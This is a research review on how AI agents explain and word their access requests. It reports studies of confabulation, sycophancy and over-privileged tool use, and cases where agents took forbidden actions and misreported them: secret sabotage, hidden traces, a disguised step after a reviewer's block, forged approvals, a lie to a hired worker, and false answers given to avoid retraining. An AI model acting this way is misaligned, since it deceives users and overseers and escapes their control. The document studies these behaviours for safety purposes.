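| DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | Chua and Evans | 7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, lowest of 12 | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, highest of 12 | Young | 89.9% |

Reasoning models seem to disclose more than ordinary ones, but the figures depend a good deal on the test. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39% in one study and 59% in another. Young notes that three automated ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. Training can also make disclosure much rarer. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for exploiting hints during training, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

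Young's most relevant result for access requests is the gap between a model's working and its final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in the working about 87.5% of the time, but in the answer only about 28.6% of the time. The sentence attached to a request is more like the answer, because it is also short and meant for the user. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it, although an answer could also omit the hint simply because it is short. If the hint appears in the working but the answer gives another reason, confabulation is no longer a good description, because the model had already written down the real cause.

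### What a model can observe about itself

Other researchers change something inside a model and test whether it can detect the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations that go with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to a model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They made essentially no false reports when nothing had been added, so their successes weren't lucky guesses. But Lindsey stresses that failures "remain the norm" and that the models may have made up other details they gave.

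Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident, so it did better than most people in the photograph experiment. But when he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often said the word was intentional and invented an explanation for why bread had come to mind. The model evidently used its earlier internal state to judge whether the word was its own, and still got the word's origin wrong. An agent might likewise correctly report that it "decided" to ask for access but give the wrong reason.

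Success on these tests may also require less self-knowledge than it seems to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed nine sentences to the language model OLMo 3, disturbed its activations on one of them and asked it which one. It chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. However, a simple classifier that read the model's activations scored 99.1%, and a similar classifier beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance is easy to detect from the activations, so a model can find it without any general ability to inspect its own computation. The model's score also fell to 37.7% when the researchers introduced the disturbance six layers deeper in the network.

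*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model that did not mention a state researchers had planted in it, which they call a pain state. The state changed the model's behavior, and the researchers could detect it at the point where the answer forms and train the model to name it without error. But when they asked in other ways, the model reported the state no more often than in control runs, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence that some reports depend on the state they describe, because it identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports a disturbance and where the model locates it. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results on models' access to their own states "mixed", which seems fair.

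### Training models to explain themselves

Noticing a disturbance is very different from explaining a decision. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a model can explain its decisions by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o preferences that the researchers knew. They trained it on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Random numbers set how much each character cared about five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included the choices but not these numbers.

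The researchers then asked GPT-4o how heavily it was weighing each attribute, and compared its reports with the weights they inferred from its choices. The correlation was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the original model, which had not been trained on the choices, it was only 0.10, so general knowledge about what people want in a condo can't explain the result. Training on accurate reports for half of the characters raised the correlation to 0.74 for the other half, and also helped the model report preferences that the researchers had not instilled. Even at 0.74, about 45% of the variation in the weights is unaccounted for.

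Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to disclose what had influenced them. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether the insertion changed the model's decision (influence) and whether the explanation cited it (mention), scoring each 1 for yes and 0 for no. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says this was to be helpful. With the word "secretly" added, the model might decide that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation would mention the secrecy if it changed the decision and leave it out otherwise.

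During training, the model earned a reward whenever it mentioned an insertion that had influenced its answer, or didn't mention one that had no influence. The researchers measured success by the correlation between influence and mention over many questions, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would score zero. The scores of two small models rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a set of questions they had not trained on.

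The skill transferred poorly to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, one of the two models gained a slight ability to disclose the effect of a user's opinion, and the other gained none. Cheah and colleagues also tried simpler training, in which the models answered only yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned to predict this about as well, with a correlation of over 0.66, but still struggled to mention the same influences in their explanations.

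Developers could use such training to make agents disclose causes that the developers already know about, such as a standing instruction to resubmit blocked commands. The weak transfer suggests that an agent might still fail to disclose a cause its developers did not think to include. None of these studies tested requests for access, and newer models have replaced most of those they used.

### Two accounts from agents in use

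Michael and Roesner found a possible confabulation when they tested the Claude chatbot. They had connected it to a Gmail account and set its permission for creating drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the action was flagged as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked Claude why it hadn't asked, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the skipped approval at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

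Claude's answer is typical of a well-meaning assistant, and it may have been unable to see what set the flag. Michael and Roesner believe that a reviewing model was approving actions without telling the user. If so, Claude may have been explaining a decision made by another part of the product, much as a person might explain why they chose a photograph they had actually rejected.

But the answer may also be true. The tests included asking chatbots to draft and send an email, and a user who asks for a draft has in some sense permitted one. Either Claude or the reviewer could have reasoned that way, but the researchers could not see inside the product to check. Varying the prompt would test this explanation. If Claude still skipped approval when nothing in the prompt suggested permission, and still said it had inferred permission, the explanation would be false. Even a true explanation would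 not have justified the action, because the user had chosen a setting that required Claude to ask.

Agents also make false statements about the world, which are easier to expose. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a July 2025 incident involving Replit, a platform for building software with AI. A customer, SaaStr, had repeatedly told Replit's agent not to change the code. The agent still ran a command that wiped a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then said the deletion could not be undone, but a restore worked.

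This was a factual error about consequences. Because it concerned the database rather than the agent's motives, trying the restore was enough to settle it. The error made the situation sound worse than it was, so a user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data or approved a large, unnecessary job to rebuild it. An agent requesting access could also make the opposite mistake and promise that a deletion is reversible when no backup exists. The slides' conclusion that "the agent's own report is not evidence" is a little too strong, since the report of lost data was correct and worth acting on, but the claim about recovery needed a separate check.

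### When an invented reason is good enough

A user who approves a package installation may care only whether the task requires the access, not what made the agent ask for it. If the task does require it, that justifies the request regardless of what caused it, just as 36 plus 59 is 95 regardless of how Claude calculated it.

This is a good argument when the user can check the justification and the access granted allows only the action being justified. Much everyday approval meets both conditions, or could. In those cases, a false account of the agent's motives does little harm.

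The argument fails when something the agent read prompted the request. Suppose an outsider has planted a line in a file telling agents to obtain network access, and the project also happens to lack a package. The agent requests network access and cites the missing package. The user confirms that the package is missing and approves. The justification was true, but the user would have wanted to know about the planted line, because whoever wrote it probably has a use for the connection and the agent may follow further instructions from the same source. Michael and Roesner point out that agents unavoidably mix up instructions with data.

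The hint experiments are close to a laboratory version of this problem, since a piece of text changes what the model does and the model often cites something else in its explanation. If Nisbett and Wilson's theory applies to models, it suggests that their explanations will be accurate when the real cause is also the obvious one, such as a plain error message, and inaccurate when the cause is unusual. Users would then get the least reliable explanations for the requests whose origin most needs investigating.

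The cause of a request also matters for standing permissions, because it helps predict what the agent will do next. If the agent asked because it retries every blocked command with more access, it will also retry commands that the sandbox blocked for good reason, and a broad enough standing rule would let them through without another prompt.

Some users can't check the justification and have to treat it as evidence. It is useful evidence only if the agent would have written something less convincing for an unnecessary request. Suppose nine in ten requests are necessary, and an agent writes a convincing reason for 98% of the necessary ones and 90% of the unnecessary ones. A convincing reason then raises the probability that a request is necessary from 90% to about 90.7%.

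## Why would an agent make a request sound safer than it is?

An agent requesting access can give a reason, such as "I need network access to install a missing test package," and can also promise an outcome, such as "Nothing else will change." In the phone experiments, an unsupported promise raised approval more clearly than a specific reason did. An agent could learn to write such promises even if no developer wanted it to and it had no plan to deceive anyone, because two ordinary parts of training may favor them.

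Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a very large collection (pre-training). They then train it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning). After that, many developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and train the model to give the kind people choose (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). People can't rate every response during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. Developers can also have agents practice on tasks and reward them for finishing.

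### Ratings reward what people like

Sycophancy is a trained tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of accuracy. Someone who asks an agent to fix a test wants it fixed without trouble, so they would like to hear that the agent's request is safe.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of sycophancy in human ratings. They took a set of comparisons that Anthropic had used to train helpful models, described each pair of responses by 23 features, and tested which features predicted the response people chose. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs, and they also preferred truthful ones. These preferences conflict only when the truth contradicts the user's beliefs, and a rater who can't check the truth then has little to go on except whether the response matches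 those beliefs.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects the raters. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and to write programs. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge output from before and after this training, with three minutes per answer and ten per program. The judges earned more for correct decisions.

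| Task and training reward | Wrong output accepted before | Wrong output accepted after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading questions, general chat ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. On the reading task, the trained models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more believable made-up evidence. The judges were making an effort, since they used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

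In the programming experiment, the reward was based on tests instead of ratings. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests and failed harder ones. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding a model for passing a shallow check instead of meeting the real goal, and glancing at a one-sentence access request is a very shallow check.

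Nobody had told these models to mislead. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. That is consistent with the models having no hidden plan, though the detector may have missed one. The models were small and are now old, and none was asking for access.

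### An overly agreeable model, and newer measurements

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism quotes the company as saying that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness and released the update because other results were good, although some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style. This is OpenAI's own account of its private training, but it shows that a company can unintentionally make a model more eager to please.

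Sycophancy continued after the withdrawal. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no significant increase or decrease in this bias since 2024.

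Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 people also complicates the idea that users prefer flattery. Participants found a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, and talking to the ordinary one brought people with opposite leanings closer together, despite its bias. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. An approver might likewise learn to discount an agent's claim that a request is safe. But the approver would then discount true assurances as well as false ones, which wouldn't help identify the dangerous request.

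Ratings may also be less to blame than people usually assume. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, echoes the user's opinions, and flatters the user in personal advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

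One of the larger later increases came from a different stage, a final round of training that rewarded answers that can be checked automatically. After it, the model OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. This is a single result, and most other scores moved much less, but it suggests that developers can't assume such rewards are harmless just because no human rater is involved.

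These scores should be read with some caution. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work showing that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also cites criticism that many scores come from automated judges that have never been compared with human judgment. In another study it cites, asking only "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers on average. If a user asks an agent this about its own request, the agent may retract its assurance with no better reason than it had for giving it.

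If Yang, Zehr and colleagues are right, changing how people rate responses will not be enough to stop over-assurance, because a model may already have learned to reassure from examples earlier in its training.

### Rewards for finishing make a refusal costly

An agent that stops at a permission prompt hasn't finished its task. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that optimizing an agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome." They gave this as a reason to have a separate model handle approvals, but presented no experiment to support the claim about pressure.

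Training could teach an agent to reassure approvers whether or not the reassurance is true. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and that it always finishes if it gets the access it requests and never finishes without it. If approvers grant 85% of its plainly worded requests and 95% of those with a reassuring sentence, adding the sentence earns the agent an average of 0.10 more points per request. Training reinforces whatever earned more points, so the agent would add such sentences more often. If graders catch one false assurance in 20, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed 2 points, twice the value of finishing the task, before false reassurance scored worse than a plain request.

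The argument depends on training in which requests can be refused. If the training environment approves every request, wording doesn't affect the reward, so task rewards alone can't teach an agent to make its requests sound safer. They could still teach it to ask for too much access, since broad access makes most tasks easier to finish.

OpenAI's results also suggest that agents sometimes overstate their need. Trębacz and colleagues report that when the reviewing model refuses a request, Codex finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. In those cases, the agent could do without the access it had requested. But the reviewer refuses only about 1% of requests, presumably the more doubtful ones, so the same may not be true of requests in general.

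### Overeager agents and honest mistakes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It might follow malicious instructions planted in something it reads, or it might pursue goals of its own. The other two reasons involve no hostility, and Anthropic says it has specific examples of both from internal testing. An overeager agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges how much its action will affect, for example by assuming that only its own tests use a shared resource.

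In Anthropic's internal examples, the first of these can look natural. A user asked one agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project), and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server. Another agent hit a login error and began searching files and settings for other credentials without asking. A third had to cancel a user's job and tried to delete the one with the closest matching name, though it might have belonged to someone else.

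The clearest case of excessive access appears in Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The reviewing model blocked the action because of the mismatch. The role does include access to the bills, so the task would have succeeded, and a sentence such as "this sets up the billing access you asked for" would have been true but incomplete. Anthropic doesn't report what Claude wrote or why it chose the role, so the published facts show excessive access but not over-assurance.

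Both kinds of error make an agent likely to overstate a request's safety without meaning to mislead. An agent that believes a database is a test copy will call a deletion safe, and an agent that thinks the user obviously wants something done will see no reason to mention that nobody asked for it.

### How often agents take more than they need

The main study of excessive privilege is *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 544 simulated tasks and gave the agent six tools for each, any of which could do the job. Three had ordinary privileges and three had more power than the task needed. One task was to record an employee's new manager. An ordinary tool made the change through the normal personnel system, while a more powerful one wrote directly to the database and skipped the checks. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary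 error, such as a lost connection, and the researchers counted how often the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks. Failures of ordinary tools were a large part of the cause. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but it chose one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

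Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the same tasks on eight models in October. They also counted every use of a powerful tool, including uses after all the ordinary tools had failed once. These later uses were unnecessary too, because trying an ordinary tool a second time would have worked.

| Model | Powerful tool too early, original study | Powerful tool too early, rerun | Any powerful tool, rerun |
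|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |

The two studies agree fairly well except on Llama, which in the rerun often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The last column matters most for access requests. Kimi usually tried the ordinary tools first and then took the powerful one. On a real machine, an agent would ask for more access at about that point. It could truthfully say that the standard tools had failed, and the user would not learn that trying them again would have worked.

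Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably help. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It made one small model much better at refusing them but raised its use of excessive privilege from 50.4% to 60.7%. Parkinson and colleagues had more success when they labeled each tool with how much power it had and told agents to use the least power necessary. On Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

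Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied agents' actions that went beyond the task. They wrote 500 harmless coding tasks that gave an agent opportunities to overstep. In one, the user asks for a folder to be tidied, and among the junk is a backup file with the only copy of some working passwords. Over about 7,500 runs with permission checks turned off, three of the four products tested overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. The fourth, OpenHands, tends to ask before continuing and overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, so the product around a model can matter more than the model.

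Telling the agent what it was allowed to do also helped. In 76 paired tasks, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt spelled out the limits, but overstepped in 17.1% of tasks when the researchers removed that passage. The gap was only 2.6 percentage points in the larger set, where other features of the tasks also varied. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic rules had marked as overstepping were fine, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

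A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), recorded overeager behavior in 19.51% of 10,000 harmless runs. The software was designed to give more runs to the tasks that provoked this behavior most, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary work.

### Five assurances and how each can be false

Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners deciding on a request care about its scope, its risk and whether they can undo the result. A reassuring sentence tends to address these points. The examples below are invented, apart from the billing case.

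| Assurance | What the agent writes | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | "This setup script is safe to run." | The agent has read the script, but the script downloads a second program that it hasn't read. |
| Temporary | "I only need this key for one test." | The key has no expiry date and keeps working until somebody deletes it. |
| Read-only | "I'll only look at the billing data." | The role it asks for also allows changes, as the one in Anthropic's billing case did. |
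| Reversible | "You can restore anything I delete from Git." | Git, which stores earlier versions of a project's files, can't restore a file it never tracked, and developers usually keep password files out of it. |
| Already approved | "You already approved this cleanup." | The user agreed to delete branches on their own machine, and the agent is about to delete them on the shared server. |

"I'll only look" and "I only need this for one test" can accurately describe what the agent plans to do. They become over-assurance when the user thinks they describe the permission itself, which may allow much more and last much longer. For example, Michael and Roesner found that a Claude Cowork permission was still active in a reopened session, so the access lasted longer than the user expected.

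"Already approved" is probably the easiest of the five to get wrong in good faith. Anthropic tested its reviewing model on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and the model let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the model recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't authorized it to overwrite the project's shared history. If a model used only to check for consent makes this mistake, an agent in the middle of a task can surely make it too.

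### The missing measurement

No study seems to have measured how often agents make permission requests sound safer than they are. The claim that they do is inferred from related findings, each with decent evidence: models tend to tell users what they want to hear, training can make wrong answers more convincing, and agents often take more access than they need. None of these experiments examined how agents word their requests for access.

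The closest evidence comes from a test in *SEAM* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screens. The researchers checked whether agents that had taken a harmful action mentioned any risk in their messages to the person. In one condition, the model Kimi K3 acted harmfully in 38.1% of runs, and did so without naming a risk in 37.8% of runs. When the person had already stated the risk and asked for the action anyway, these figures were 24.1% and 23.4%. Failing to mention a risk is different from making a false promise, and some of the messages came after the action, when the person could no longer refuse. Still, people can't rely on an agent to mention a danger beforehand if it fails to mention it after causing harm.

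When an agent claims that something is safe, temporary, read-only, reversible or approved, researchers could use logs that companies already keep to check the claim against what the agent had looked at. Comparing versions of the same model before and after each stage of training would show which of the two pressures, if either, was responsible.

### Too many warnings

People get used to warnings, so training agents to mention every risk may not solve the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies from 2010 and 2013 in which people came to accept consent dialogs out of habit. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

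In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 needed review and the reviewing model refused 7. If the agent had attached a warning to all 720, about 99% of the warnings would have been on actions the reviewer considered acceptable. Users would quickly learn to skip the warnings, and some would turn the prompts off altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

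Caution also leaves work unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of excessive privilege in Parkinson and colleagues' rerun, but completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, even though a second try would have worked.

Blanket warnings and blanket reassurance both fail because an agent can write either without having checked anything. "This may have unintended effects" is true of almost every command. A specific warning such as "I have not read this package's install script" is just as short and lets the user know what to check before approving. To train agents to write specific warnings, developers would have to reward them for accurately reporting what they had checked, even when the report led the user to refuse.

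## Have agents misled people deliberately to gain access?

Suppose an agent asks for network access "to install a missing test package." It has deceived the user deliberately only if (1) the reason is false, (2) the model has access to the truth and treats the reason as false, and (3) the falsehood serves a goal, such as getting the request approved. Confabulation doesn't meet the second condition, because the model has no access to the real cause of its request.

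Researchers can test whether an agent gave a false reason deliberately. They can compare the reason with logs of what the agent did, and check the model's written reasoning or activations for signs that it had the correct information. To find out whether the false reason serves a goal, they can change what it would achieve and see whether the model still gives it.

What a finding of deception shows depends on the setting. Some experiments tell a model to deceive, for example by swaying another model that reviews its actions, and these show what the model is able to do. Others create a situation that rewards deception but leave the choice to the model, which tests how it behaves under pressure. Only ordinary use can show how often models deceive when nobody has arranged for it, and this is where evidence is scarcest.

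### A false reason to get past a CAPTCHA

In 2023, OpenAI's model GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that ran the test, later published the exchange in *The TaskRabbit example*.

The testers set up much of the situation. They told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, along with a debit card and a fake name, Mary Brown. A researcher carried out the model's browser commands by hand.

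The worker opened the account, but the model ran into another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model asked the worker for help. After solving one puzzle, the worker asked whether the model was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had "a vision impairment that makes it hard for me to see the images."

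This case meets all three conditions. The testers gave the model the plan to hire someone, the fake name and the hint, but the published transcript contains no instruction to lie to the worker. However, the testers withheld the exact wording of the opening prompt.

The lie may not have made much difference. The worker had already solved one CAPTCHA without being given a reason, and might have solved the next one anyway. The second puzzle expired before the model submitted the solution, so the model never gained access. The worker was also not the model's user and had no control over its permissions.

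### Cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, describes a few cases from internal testing and use. In these cases, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them.

In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files, found a way around the restriction and removed the traces afterward. It wrote in a code comment that removing them would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic calls this explanation technically plausible, since programmers compare versions of files to see what has changed, and leftover temporary edits clutter the comparison.

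Anthropic then searched the model's activations for features, which are patterns of activity that researchers have linked to particular concepts. It also used an activation verbalizer, a method that turns activations into ordinary language. Features linked to strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the cleanup, and the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection."

In another case, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that number without disclosing that it had seen the answer, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight." The evidence of deception is much stronger here, because the model wrote down why it chose the margin.

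A third case is closer to an access request. Mythos Preview attempted a step that needed higher permissions, and Claude Code's reviewing model blocked it. Mythos Preview acknowledged that the block was appropriate but then tried to disguise the step, and the reviewer blocked it again. Mythos Preview was trying to mislead an approver, but it did not give a false reason for the step.

Anthropic found such behavior in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. Its automated search found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version. However, the search can count only the cover-ups it detects, and most sessions contain nothing to conceal. A more useful figure would be how often the model concealed a serious violation after committing one. Anthropic mentions a few dozen significant incidents in internal use and describes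 three that involved concealment. If there were no others, the rate would be very roughly one in ten.

In March 2026, a few weeks before the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not "currently see" models pursuing goals of their own in practice. The incidents it listed were unauthorized actions, such as uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and it attributed them to overeagerness. The April findings don't contradict that statement, because Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no hidden goal and had been trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means. But a model can lie to finish the task its user gave it, so the absence of independent goals doesn't rule out deception.

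### Could the innocent explanation be true?

It is normal to want clean file comparisons, and the model may have written its comment sincerely. It may also have meant both to tidy the files and to hide what happened, because the same cleanup does both.

The internal measurements are evidence against the innocent explanation, but they are hard to interpret. A feature linked to concealment might be active because the model is hiding something, or because the code it is writing resembles code that hides things. The verbalizer's descriptions can also sound plausible but be wrong. When Anthropic looked for signs that the model suspected a test, a second internal measure agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

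The case of the leaked answer provides better support for the measurements, because they distinguished the accident from the concealment. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the overly broad search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features linked to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features linked to avoiding suspicion were active while the model chose its margin of error.

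Anthropic could test the tidiness explanation more directly by putting the model in the same situation but with permission to edit the files, so that there was nothing to hide, and seeing whether it still removed the traces. It could also suppress the concealment features and see whether the cleanup stopped. The company ran this second kind of experiment on another reckless behavior and found that changing a feature's strength changed how often the behavior occurred. For the cover-ups, it reports only which features were active.

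Skeptics also argue that a model that recognizes a test may act out the story it thinks the researchers want. This explanation is less convincing for the Mythos Preview cases. Anthropic found signs that the model suspected a test in 7.6% of turns in its automated behavioral tests, but in only 7 of about 2,700 turns in a sample of internal Claude Code sessions. Still, a task with a forbidden answer looks rather like a test, even during real work.

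To make an earlier version of the model less aware of being tested, Anthropic suppressed the relevant activations. If role-play caused deception, this should have reduced it, but the model's tendency to deceive changed little. The model also became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse.

### Fake identities in a government test

Role-play is harder to rule out in a more serious case from July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether agents could solve a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused to approve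 the code.

This deception was more elaborate than GPT-4's, and it targeted a real person who could approve or refuse. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, disabled the developers' filters against hacking and set no rule against deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But agents also overstepped those limits in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

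Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Santa Fe Institute professor Melanie Mitchell giving the skeptical view: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, replies that agents from several companies have taken unauthorized routes when these looked useful, even though the companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

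Mitchell's explanation fits this case well. Tricking people is an ordinary part of hacking, so an agent told to hack could reasonably treat lying as part of the job. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would behave when fixing a test for its user. Hobbhahn's point is about unauthorized action in general, which agents can take without lying to anyone. If the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, its behavior is weaker evidence about whether it would deceive a real person, though it presumably still knew the identities were false.

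### Simulated workplaces

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful behavior in invented workplaces. In one scenario, an agent helps run experiments for an AI company. The project lead has overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own states.

In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro decided that canceling the experiment would alert the team and that it should "intervene subtly." It secretly changed the experiment to have no effect, then reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. The false report hid an unauthorized action but did not gain the model access, because it already had the access it needed.

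Gemini intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20, and the other ten models in none. Each model had only 20 runs, so one that deceived 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no deception. Many models interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without authorization in 13 runs, but told the team each time.

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It intervened secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these numbers are too small to settle whether it was playing a role. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they designed the scenarios to produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, so the rates don't fairly rank the models or predict behavior in ordinary use.

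In a related simulation, Gemini, acting as a security agent, made changes without authorization and forged its supervisor's name as the approver. It deleted files after learning that it could lose write access for making unauthorized changes. The supervisor had told it to implement whatever it thought would make the company harder to breach, so it may have believed it had permission, but that would not explain why it forged the name.

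The study also tested whether models would answer falsely to serve a goal. They read 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and judged whether it had followed them, so the correct answer was always "no". When Mythos Preview was told that answering "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, it wrongly answered "yes" in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When it was told that answering "yes" would have that effect instead, the figure fell to 16.7%.

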